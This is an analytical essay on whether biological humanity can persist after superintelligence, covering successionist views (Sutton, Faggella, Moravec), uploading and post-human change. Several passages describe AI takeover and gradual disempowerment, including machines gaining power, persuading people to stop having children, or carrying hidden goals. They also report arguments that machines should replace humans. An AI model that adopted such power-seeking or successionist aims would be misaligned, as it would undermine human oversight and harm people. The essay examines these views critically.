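# Whether humanity can last as a human population after superintelligence

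## What it would mean for humanity to continue

Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about what would happen to humans if machines became far more capable than people. Concretely, the question is whether human adults will still be having children and raising them ten thousand years from now, in a world that also contains far more capable beings. Some writers expect machines to take humanity's place, and welcome this. Others expect people to turn themselves into something no longer human. Still others think humans can survive alongside more capable beings, though some of them think this would require a single governing power strong enough to protect humans.

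Human continuity means the lasting existence of a population of biological humans who are born, grow up and have children. The definition includes having children because a population could survive for a very long time without doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, points out that a person who kept the mortality of a twenty-year-old would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years. Suppose medicine gave this to all eight billion people now alive, and they then stopped having children. At a steady one-in-a-thousand risk of death per year, some 360,000 of them would still be alive after ten thousand years. *Homo sapiens* would not be extinct, but it would not have continued in the sense meant here, because there would have been no children for almost all of that time.

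### Superintelligence, AGI, uploads and post-humans

A superintelligence is an artificial or enhanced mind that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) argues that this process might lead to superintelligence, which it roughly defines as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The term has lately been used more loosely too. *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in late September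 2026 renaming all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". That usage includes every chatbot, but the older, narrower meaning is the one that matters for the human future.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. It means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The first condition matches what the leading AI companies say they are trying to build. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from MIRI, a research institute that warns against this effort, summarises their goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do. The cost condition is an addition, and it matters because an employer has little reason to replace a worker with a machine that does the same job at a higher price.

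An upload is a working copy of a human brain that runs on a computer. Bostrom describes three steps for making one: scan a particular brain in enough detail, use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons that did the thinking, and run it on a powerful computer. If this worked, the result would be software with the memory and personality of the original. It could also copy itself in the minutes or hours it takes to copy a large program, whereas a human generation takes decades.

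Uploads are one kind of post-human, a being that descends from humans or was made by them but differs so much in body or mind that it is no longer human. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* instead uses "posthuman" for a condition of the world, which a society can reach on criteria such as population size, life expectancy or control over sensory input. Bostrom says that nobody's nature has to be modified for this. A society of very long-lived people who still bore and raised children could be posthuman in Bostrom's sense and entirely human in the sense used here.

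### Population, control and values

"The survival of humanity" may mean the survival of the biological population, of human control over events, or of human values, which other beings might carry. Any of these can last while the others end.

Humans could lose control even while their population thrives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gradual way this could happen. People and institutions hand important decisions to automated systems because the systems look more capable or more reliable. Each handover may be sensible on its own, but together they weaken the institutions through which people contest decisions and change the rules, until humans hold formal authority but have no real influence. The loss is permanent if people also have no realistic way to regain that influence, and a large, healthy population could live under these conditions indefinitely.

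Conversely, humanity could die out with humans making every decision and no machine involved. Émile Torres (2025) notes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that if fertility stays below the replacement level, the population eventually disappears, even though many people go on having children. Torres also imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone on Earth that birth is always a harm, after which the species dies out over 120 years, though one might object that people so persuaded are hardly in control.

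Some human values could outlast humans. Chalmers considers a machine that values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence. Science, a human value, might flourish under such a machine for a very long time, but Chalmers sees no reason to expect humans to survive with it in the long run. Even if a machine valued human life, but only as one instance of conscious life, human prospects would be unclear. A human population could also survive but lose its values. Bostrom mentions mind-control technology that someone uses worldwide to change what people want. Later generations would still be human, but they would have aims that someone else chose.

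Sienicki and Sienicki use slightly different categories, describing the state of the world by biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful human agency. Agency corresponds to control. Capacity is an additional category, covering the organisational, technological and economic means that keep a global civilisation running, and humans could lose it and remain numerous. They insist that one kind of loss does not automatically lead to another. Global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and collapse does not imply extinction, because people live widely dispersed and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. Anyone who argues that AI will end the species therefore needs to explain how even the last survivors would die. One also cannot multiply the separate chances of avoiding each outcome to get the chance of avoiding all of them, because they may not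 be independent.

This scheme does not count values carried on by successors. The paper classes human extinction as an existential catastrophe on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects, and grants that the classification would have to change if successors could carry those prospects on. For human continuity, only biological survival counts directly, with the further condition that people have children. Capacity and agency matter as causes of survival, because a population without agency lives at the discretion of whoever has it.

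### Chalmers's four options and Bostrom's four trajectories

Chalmers lists four places that humans might have in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans survive with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side has moved into a virtual world. Under inferiority, humans share a world with the machines but are the lesser party. Chalmers prefers integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves. In the long run, this would probably mean giving up the biological brain entirely.

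Of Chalmers's options, isolation and inferiority are the ones that include a continuing human population, and he finds both unattractive or perhaps unworkable. Under integration, someone alive today might wake up as software and count as the same individual, but if everyone integrated, there would be no more human births. The list also describes what "we" do, though some people could integrate while others decline. The fate of the human population would then depend on how many decline and on what their children choose.

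Bostrom sorts the possible long-run courses of civilisation into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, never ending for good or developing into something new. Bostrom thinks this requires a finely tuned mechanism, strong enough to bring down every advanced society but too weak to wipe out the species. In a plateau, technology levels off, either near its current level or after considerable further growth, but before the human condition changes fundamentally. In posthumanity, the human condition does change fundamentally.

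A human population continues in both recurrent collapse and plateau, the two scenarios Bostrom considers least likely to last. If each period carries some chance that civilisation will leave a narrow band of development, upward or downward, over enough periods it almost surely will, unless that chance shrinks fast enough. Bostrom redraws the trajectories on a longer axis to show how thin the band of "the human condition" is, and how odd it looks for a civilisation to stay inside it for ever.

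This argument is strong on technology but much weaker on people. The vertical axis measures a civilisation's level of development, not whether any of its inhabitants are still human. Bostrom's sketch of a world with uploads mentions "remaining biological human beings" in passing, as one of the groups whose intelligence might improve. The posthuman family therefore has to be divided into futures where a human population lives in a world that others have transformed and futures where no humans are left. Bostrom's four families do not show which is more likely, though almost everything in dispute about human continuity depends on it.

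### What "extinction" leaves out

Bostrom notes that a species can go extinct by dying out or by changing into something that no longer counts as the same species. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) names this difference. Terminal extinction is the end of *Homo sapiens* for good, whether or not anything comes after, and final extinction is the end of *Homo sapiens* with no successor. If genetic engineering produced a new species of post-humans within a generation or two, and the remaining unmodified people then dwindled away, that would be terminal extinction without final extinction.

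Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor. If a badly designed machine killed everyone to turn the planet into paperclips, final extinction would therefore not have occurred, because the machine would be a successor. Torres puts this case in a separate category, normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

A writer can oppose "human extinction" and still expect *Homo sapiens* to end, depending on what "human" covers. Torres's 2025 article on superintelligence cites Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and one by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that includes descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. Suppose human extinction means that members of humanity once existed and no longer do.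 If intelligent machines with at least comparable moral status replaced every living person, and those machines counted as our descendants, humanity would still exist under either definition, so human extinction would not have happened. Someone who wants to preserve the species and someone who wants to replace it could therefore both sign a statement opposing human extinction. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, concludes that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker defines the terms.

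Torres's most striking example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote, with Nate Soares, a book warning that superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth. Yet Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes him telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism was not the worry: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." In another conversation it quotes, Yudkowsky says that sacrificing humanity for good successors would be acceptable if it were the only way, but adds that this is not the choice we face. These are spoken remarks collected in a hostile essay, but they fit a concern with final and normative extinction better than one with terminal extinction.

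Torres goes further than the definitions allow, however. To count post-humans as human is not yet to predict that the old kind of human will disappear, let alone to wish for it. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, recognises this by separating a replacement view from a coexistence view, whose holders want post-humans to exist and *Homo sapiens* to remain. Torres then argues that coexistence is wholly implausible, because post-humans would have no reason to keep people who are useless and in the way. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how powerful beings would behave, and it needs evidence of its own. (Whether terminal extinction would be a bad thing is a further dispute again.)

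### Why the question has become practical

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades. MIRI's paper does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that by November 2026 people in San Francisco were discussing recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds the next, as perhaps only months away. Someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories told Teslo that he expected humanity to be permanently disempowered under a machine he hoped would be benevolent, and that he was more afraid that everyone might die. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of what the laboratories intend, but others speak under their own names. In October Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological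 bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this as a call to replace humans, though the words are compatible with people remaining on Earth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) adds that Musk still voices concern about AI safety. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, traces the sentiment to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1987 looked forward to machines that would call themselves our descendants. People with the money and the laboratories now talk this way about the near future. Researchers have also begun to include the human population in formal models. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) works out how well aligned with human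 interests AI must be for people to survive as machines grow more abundant, and finds that natural selection may favour less alignment than that.

### A century, ten thousand years, a million years

The answer depends heavily on the time span. A century covers the arrival of superintelligence, if it arrives, and the lives of people now in school. It is also nearly long enough for a species to die out simply by having no children, which Torres puts at 120 years. Ten thousand years is roughly the time since farming began, when about five million people were alive by Bostrom's figures. No government has lasted nearly that long. A million years is at least five times the age of *Homo sapiens*, which Bostrom puts at 100,000 years in one place and about 200,000 in another. Over that span, evolution alone might change people a good deal, making it hard to say whether humanity had continued or become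 something else.

How low the risk must be also depends on the time span. If the human population had a one per cent chance of coming to an end in every century, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years and practically no chance of lasting a million. For even odds of lasting ten thousand years, the risk per century must average no more than about one in 145, and for even odds of lasting a million years, about one in 14,000. The risk need not be constant. Bostrom suggests that it might drop steeply once the most dangerous technologies have arrived and people or their successors have settled other worlds. But he is writing about the survival of civilisation, whether or not its members are human, and a civilisation could become very safe while its human population dwindled.

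## The view that machines will and should succeed us

People who look forward to machines taking humanity's place often describe it as an inheritance. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children". In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes him saying that he was less alarmed than many because he regarded these machines as our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". Parents do not usually think it tragic when their children outlive and outdo them. On this view, if machines came from us, carried on human science and art, and went where human bodies cannot survive, they would be our heirs as much as any child is. Moravec expected people to retire comfortably on the machines' work for a while and then fade away.

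The comparison helps explain why someone might not mind being outdone, but it doesn't explain why humanity would fade away. Individual parents fade because they age and die. A population does not age in this sense, since it keeps having children, and people who build mind children could still have human children too.

### Sutton's four premises

The computer scientist Richard Sutton offers an argument where Moravec offers a comparison. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that succession to digital intelligence or to augmented humans is inevitable, for four reasons:

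1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

The argument doesn't depend on a hostile machine, a laboratory accident or a particular date. It also doesn't require anyone to want succession. Patel immediately accepted the argument's four premises.

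Governments can restrict one technology without agreeing on how the world should be run, even though Sutton is right that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole. Bitter enemies have agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals and to ban biological weapons. But the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the ban, and a restriction on superintelligence would have to hold for as long as anyone was able to build one. The lack of a world authority therefore makes succession more likely, but I don't think it makes it inevitable. That lack may also be temporary, because the first people to control a superintelligence, or the machine itself, might become powerful enough to decide for everyone. Such a ruler could protect a human population or get rid of it.

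The two claims about research are harder to dispute. Sutton thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are a dead end, because they imitate what people write and have no goals by which to judge what they learn. He is still sure that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, and a mistaken approach would only delay them. The forecast could come true even if they never do, because people can build things they do not understand. There is also no obvious ceiling at the human level. Patel mentions the programs that play the board game Go: AlphaGo could beat any human player, AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time, and MuZero improved on AlphaZero. Most of life lacks Go's fixed rules and clear winner, but it would be a strange coincidence if progress elsewhere stopped exactly where the best humans are. If development does stop there, it will probably be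 because people decided to stop it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that intelligence brings power. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Resources help with almost any goal, so a being that is much better at achieving goals should tend to end up with more of them. Among people the link is weak. The cleverest people do not run most governments or own most of the land, because law, inheritance, weapons and numbers also bring power. The link is much stronger between species, and nobody expects chimpanzees to outmanoeuvre us. A superintelligence is by definition far more intelligent than the best humans, so the comparison between species probably fits better.

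Even so, the claim holds only for machines that keep what they gain. A machine that pursued its owner's goals would pass its gains on, much as a fund manager does, and power would end up with whichever humans owned the best machines. Sutton also warns that a machine mind that grows by absorbing what its copies have learned could take in viruses or hidden goals, which might take it over. If that danger is serious, many wary machines might share power instead of one mind holding all of it, though it is unclear whether humans would be any safer among them.

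### Losing power and dying out

Suppose that all four premises are true. The conclusion is then about who holds power, and it is silent on whether there will still be human children. Sutton says, as a sort of consolation, that most people have never had much influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. The title of his episode in an interview series run by Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, makes the same point: Faggella's *Richard Sutton* has the subtitle "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". But powerless people have gone on having children throughout history. (Their rulers needed their labour, of course, which machines may not.)

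To get from Sutton's conclusion to the end of the human population, one has to add something like this:

5. The beings who gain most of the resources and power will kill humans or leave them too little to live on, or else humans will stop having human children.

No part of this premise follows from the first four. It needs separate evidence about how strong competition would be, how people without power could make a living, and what kind of children they would choose to have. Sutton's conclusion is weaker still because it allows for succession by augmented humans. If augmented people had human children who were augmented later, as children are educated now, the human population would continue even though the people in charge had changed a great deal.

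Sutton compares humanity to the Neanderthals, who he says gave rise to *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals were in fact a separate population that interbred with ours a little and then disappeared, so the real history supports the missing premise better than Sutton's version does. Other cases count against the premise. Humans have driven many species to extinction, but they keep more than a billion cattle because cattle are useful, and they leave countless insects alone because nobody has a reason to bother with them. What happened to each species depended on what humans wanted from it or from its habitat.

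Someone can favour handing over nearly everything to AI and still expect humans to survive. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a case for letting AI systems that pursue the good make the large decisions. One objection is that the result might be alien to human values. Part of the reply is that the future would probably be far from ideal anyway, and that human values will change a great deal over long periods with or without AI. The piece also proposes a deal in which current values govern the region of space around us, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Since the nearby region would be a tiny fraction of the whole, the successors would give up very little by agreeing, and people could still have far more than they use today. But the deal would last only as long as the stronger side kept to it.

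The AI developer who told Teslo he expected permanent disempowerment roughly shares Sutton's forecast, but without the missing premise. He does not share Sutton's enthusiasm, and said this was not the outcome he preferred.

### Sutton's case for pride

Sutton goes beyond the forecast and encourages people to think positively about succession. One reason he gives is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence would mean they had succeeded. He also asks his audience to take the point of view of the universe, whose history he divides into four stages: dust gives way to stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without knowing how they work. Designed minds could be understood and deliberately improved,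 and could go on to design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this new stage.

The forecast that machines will succeed us could hold even if we don't understand them, but understanding affects how proud we could be of creating them. If developers produce superintelligence by training systems whose workings they cannot explain, they will have made something powerful without learning what a mind is. That would look more like replication than like design as Sutton describes it, and there would be less to be proud of. Patel makes a related complaint about power going very quickly to "entities we don't fully understand".

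Sutton says that we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to regard them as strangers and be horrified. Patel replies that kinship would not be enough reason to welcome them. He points out that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone who learned the next generation would be Nazis would be alarmed at handing over to them. He adds that being dissatisfied with the tsar was not a sufficient reason to support the Bolshevik Revolution, and that he would want to know what kind of change was on offer. Sutton agrees that succession could turn out well or badly and that people should try to make the future good, and he says that change should be voluntary.

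That last condition, that succession be voluntary, is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. If succession is inevitable, nobody's refusal can prevent it. Sutton may mean only that each person should be free to choose whether to take part, but then those who refused would presumably be free to go on living as humans and raising human children. Voluntariness, if respected, would therefore protect human continuity. But Sutton presents it as something to seek, and nothing in his four premises makes it likely that the most intelligent beings would respect it.

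### Faggella's "worthy successor"

Unlike Sutton, who starts from a forecast, Faggella starts from a moral claim. He holds that the proper aim of advanced AI is to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future course of life. The successor must be conscious, since otherwise there would be nobody for whom the future went well. It must also have what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing and to bring about new kinds of experience and value.

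Faggella cares what succeeds humanity. He would object to a machine that killed everyone to make paperclips, because it might feel nothing and would only ever make paperclips. He and the journalist Robert Wright discuss which succession scenarios to avoid in *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026). In the terms of the previous section, Faggella opposes normative extinction but is willing to accept terminal extinction.

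His definition includes no guarantee for the people alive at the handover, or for their children. A worthy successor might keep a human population out of kindness, or it might decide that the same land and energy could support better lives. Since "worthy" means that we would gladly leave such decisions to it, we would have no standing to complain. The definition also doesn't specify whose preference counts. "You" might gladly hand over the future while most of your neighbours refused, and Kulveit observes that arguments for succession tend to avoid the question of whether succession should go ahead without people's agreement.

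Others attach their own conditions. Faggella's interview series, The Trajectory, has an episode with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, whose title says that we should step aside if the machines are conscious. According to the episode's description, Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone from Darwinian life to minds that design their own successors, and thinks wasting this opportunity would be a worse tragedy than losing our species. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?*, would want the successors to be clearly distinct individuals as well as conscious. He notes that consciousness might come with any sufficiently capable information processing, or with only a few unusual kinds. In the second case, something that isn't conscious could outcompete us. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "successor" for something much less drastic.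 The title of his episode, Faggella's *Joe Carlsmith*, identifies it with a wiser civilisation helped by AI, and such a civilisation could be full of human families.

The forecast gives little reason to expect that these conditions will be met, which is a problem for anyone who accepts both. The process Sutton describes favours intelligence, and it favours consciousness or individuality only if these happen to come with intelligence. There is also no agreed test for consciousness, and what a machine says about its own consciousness is poor evidence. Kulveit points out that when AI personas spread without moderation, the ones that get resources from people tend to be those that claim to be conscious and form emotional bonds with their users. AI companies, by contrast, often instruct their systems to deny being conscious. Neither kind of statement depends much on whether the system feels anything.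 Faggella's position therefore gives a reason to delay the handover until someone can tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one.

### The symposium in New York

Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. One keynote speaker, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, said that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed. In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly.

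The guests Samuel spoke to afterwards wanted different things. Some were transhumanists, who hope to improve the human species through technology and perhaps eventually move it into computers. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans and then direct both its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company thought it acceptable for no humans to survive, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. These views have nearly the same consequence for whether humanity continues, unless the people the biologist would leave behind could go on living undisturbed.

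Samuel reports that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI, and she concludes that the view is becoming highly influential. Her report is good evidence that some people with relevant jobs hold it. But the organiser chose the guests, so their attendance doesn't show how common the view is in those companies, and people could attend without sharing it, as Carson did.

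Vox's other evidence is mixed. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement known as effective accelerationism in 2022, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Both statements are fairly clear, but the article also counts the investor Marc Andreessen, who called thinkers in Verdon's movement his patron saints. In his own manifesto, which Kulveit quotes, Andreessen writes that we will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". People can want AI to develop as fast as possible because they expect humans to stay in charge of it.

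A person can expect machines to succeed us without approving of it, and Musk's attitude to the prospect has changed. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls that in 2014 he posted that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. In October 2026 he used the same metaphor in a post, but was now pleased by the idea. Patel accepts Sutton's forecast but withholds approval until he knows what values the machines will have.

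### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit argues that such views appeal to people because they relieve tension. Most people who work on advancing AI know the basic argument that minds much more powerful than ours might not stay under our control, yet they keep working and want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit also points to the sadness of becoming obsolete, the dread of catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side of history, and the long experience that technology generally makes life better. A story in which AI developers are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good relieves all of these tensions. People do not have to invent the story deliberately. They combine existing ideas, such as guilt about how humans treat animals, the thought that preferring one's own species is a prejudice, and Moravec's image of machines as our children, and the combinations that relieve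 the most tension spread furthest.

This may be correct as psychology, but it does not refute the view, because people can believe a true thing for the comfort it gives them. Kulveit says he is setting aside whether these ideologies are true, though he thinks they are false and dangerous. A commenter on the post objects that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that one could write a very similar post about the appeal of AI safety. Kulveit replies that he has notes for a similar post about the belief in AI doom, and concedes that he could have used several examples.

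However, if his account is right, people at AI companies would find succession attractive whether or not it was a good idea, so the fact that many of them do is little evidence that it is. This doesn't affect Sutton's premises, which have to be judged on their own merits.

Kulveit does offer direct objections in an appendix. The most useful is that defenders of succession often switch between a modest claim, that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable, and a bold one, that the forms likely to happen if nobody intervenes are good. Sutton and Faggella can both answer that they admit bad successions are possible, but this leaves them defending only the modest claim, which gives nobody a reason to hurry. Kulveit also argues that humans, individually and collectively, could become much wiser, and that a decision to hand over to machines should wait until then. Since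 most people want their children to inherit the future, he thinks succession could in practice come about only by force or trickery.

Some people who welcome radical change in human beings still reject machine successors. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, the sociologist James Hughes (2026) returns to a dispute with the bioethicist Nick Agar, who argued in 2010 that radically enhanced people would become a hostile and alien overclass. Agar held that a power we cannot comprehend rules us even if it is benevolent. Hughes thinks this objection is weak against gradual, democratic human enhancement but strong against creating alien machine minds, for which he recommends a strict immigration policy. Torres warns that people who reject machine successors may not want *Homo sapiens* to last either. By Torres's account, many in Silicon Valley who dislike the idea of machines replacing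 us hope for an AI that will help them merge with machines or upload their minds, so that the beings who take over will be transformed versions of themselves.

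## The view that people will become something else

Humanity could also end without anyone dying or machines taking over. People might alter their own bodies and brains one improvement at a time, each for a sensible reason, until none of them was human any more. Chalmers explains why people living beside superintelligent machines would want to change, while Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, explains why they might change even if they would rather not.

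### The case for integration

Chalmers arrives at integration by ruling out three other outcomes for humans once such machines exist. Extinction is obviously undesirable from a self-interested point of view. He thinks isolation would not appeal to many people, because an isolated society shuts out knowledge of progress elsewhere. A physicist there might spend a career on a problem that machines outside the society had solved centuries earlier.

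Inferiority at least keeps people in touch with what is going on, but it may be unworkable because the machines would almost certainly be far faster than people. To a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, a person who took a minute to answer a question would seem to take nearly two years. Even if people and machines could deal with each other, Chalmers fears that inferiority would make human lives much less significant. He grants that inferiority would look better if the machines valued human happiness above all else, but he would still much rather be their peer.

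The remaining option is for people to integrate with the machines. They could start by enhancing their brains, but a biological brain can probably be improved only so far, so anyone who wants to keep up with the machines in the long run will probably have to give it up.

The last step applies only to people who want to keep pace, and it is uncertain how many would. Most people are already far less capable than the best in their field, and they find their lives significant anyway, often because of their families and friends. People still play chess decades after a computer beat the world champion. The gap between a person and a superintelligence would be much larger than any gap between two people, and a physicist who hoped to discover something new might find it unbearable. But a person who cares mainly about being a good parent or neighbour has little reason to give up her brain to keep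 pace.

### How uploading might work

Chalmers describes three main methods of uploading. In destructive uploading, which many expect to come first, technicians freeze a brain, scan it layer by layer, which destroys it, and build the upload from the scan. In gradual uploading, tiny devices enter a living brain. Each one attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to another, until the devices have replaced every neuron. Nondestructive uploading would use a scanner to record a working brain in full detail and leave it intact. In 2010 Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon.

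The effect on the human population would depend greatly on which uploading method people used. Destructive and gradual uploading each turn a human into something else, while nondestructive uploading adds a digital person and leaves the human unchanged.

Nobody knows whether any of this will work. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports a median estimate of around 40 per cent for the chance of emulating a whole brain from preserved tissue, though the answers varied widely. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected to Chalmers that neurons are not fixed components, because they keep adapting to new situations. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers, who was thinking in terms of centuries, said that a simulation would have to include this adaptation too, which requires more detail but raises no obstacle in principle.

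### Whether an upload would be conscious

An upload that felt nothing would be a poor way to survive. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so that a computer with the right organisation would be conscious. Biological theorists hold that nothing without a biological make-up can be. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, and argues for it by imagining gradual replacement:

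1. A device replaces one neuron and responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person behaves as before and still says that she is conscious.
2. More devices replace more neurons until none are left, and her behaviour never changes.
3. Her consciousness must therefore have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed throughout.
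4. If it vanished suddenly, then a single neuron, or even part of one, made the difference between full experience and none, which is very hard to believe.
5. If it faded, then at some point she had lost much of her experience, perhaps all her hearing or all sense of colour, while she reasoned normally and sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. It is hard to believe that a clear-headed person could be so wrong about her own mind.
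6. Most probably, then, her consciousness stayed, and the finished upload is conscious.

A biological theorist can accept that consciousness would fade but deny that this is absurd. Every device passes on the same signals as the neuron it replaced, so the person would report no change whether or not her experience had faded, and her report is no evidence either way. People can also be badly wrong about their own experience. Some who go blind through damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see, though their thinking is often disturbed in other ways, while the person in the thought experiment thinks perfectly well. On the biological view, a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated rainstorm is wet. Chalmers agrees about the rainstorm, but he thinks consciousness is more like computing, which a simulated computer really does.

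In his later reply, Chalmers concedes that fading consciousness is strange but not logically impossible. The argument therefore makes functionalism more plausible but does not prove it, and someone deciding whether to give up a working brain might reasonably want a stronger argument.

Chalmers also expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behave just as they always did, few will doubt that those people are conscious. Uploading could then spread through a whole society even if the biological theorists are right and it ends experience, because nobody would see anything go wrong.

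### Traits that become optional

Sotala starts from the evolutionary idea that an environment limits which creatures can last in it, and when the environment changes, the creatures eventually change too. Fish that end up in a dark cave lose their sight within a few thousand years, because those that spend no energy on useless eyes do better. Many human traits also exist because of limits on what people can do, and technology may remove those limits.

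People have separate minds because nobody can join two brains. If someone could, a group that merged into one mind might coordinate far better than any team, and being a distinct person would become optional. People also have to do most of their own thinking. If they could buy arithmetic, language and finally decisions from outside programs, they might cut away one part of the brain after another until no conscious experience was left, a possibility that Sotala takes from Bostrom. People multiply slowly because nobody can copy a mind. If copying were possible, the minds that obtained the most hardware for their copies would multiply fastest, whether or not they cared about music, friendship or parenthood.

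In each case, losing a limit makes some human trait optional. People who give up the trait gain an advantage and eventually outnumber or overpower those who keep it. A person who sees this coming gains nothing by holding back because, as Sotala writes, "If you don't do it, then someone else will."

Another of Sotala's examples doesn't fit this pattern. People who could rewrite their own desires might make themselves permanently content and then do little more than stay alive. This is tempting, but people who did it would probably be outcompeted by restless neighbours. Temptation and competition are therefore separate reasons to expect people to change, and they sometimes favour opposite changes, so a rule that protected people from competition would not remove the temptation.

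### Spiegelman's monster

Sotala compares the end of this process to "Spiegelman's monster", a strand of RNA (a molecule that carries genes, much as DNA does) from an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman describe the experiment in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967). They put RNA from a virus that infects bacteria into a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. They then moved a small sample to a fresh tube 74 times, cutting the interval between transfers in stages from twenty minutes to five. The shorter intervals favoured the strands that finished copying first.

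After the fourth transfer, the tubes stopped producing RNA that could make a working virus. By the 74th, the strand had lost 83 per cent of its length and was multiplying fifteen times as fast as the original. (Sotala gives a fall from 4,500 units to 220, or about 95 per cent, and later reviews such as *Viruses and Evolution* give similar figures.) The ability to make a virus was of no use in the tube, and shorter strands were quicker to copy, so the ability disappeared without the experimenters selecting against it. Human traits could disappear in the same way, without anyone being harmed, if keeping them took resources and brought no advantage.

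But the RNA could lose its genes only because the experimenters supplied the copying enzyme. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, used RNA that itself had to carry the gene for the key part of that enzyme. They kept it multiplying in tiny droplets for 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours. Short strands without the gene appeared and lived off the enzyme that other strands made, but they did not take over. For about the last fifty rounds, three lineages that had kept the gene coexisted fairly steadily with two that had lost it. The droplets probably helped. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* explains that such compartments let full strands survive by limiting the spread of the parasites.

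Which experiment is the better model for humans depends on whether stripped-down minds would still need anything from people who had not changed. If machines supplied everything, as Spiegelman's team supplied the enzyme, those minds would need nothing from them. Even if the later experiment is the better model, it gives only limited reason to expect human continuity. Complex strands survived in it, but all three lineages that kept the gene had changed, so the original strand was gone.

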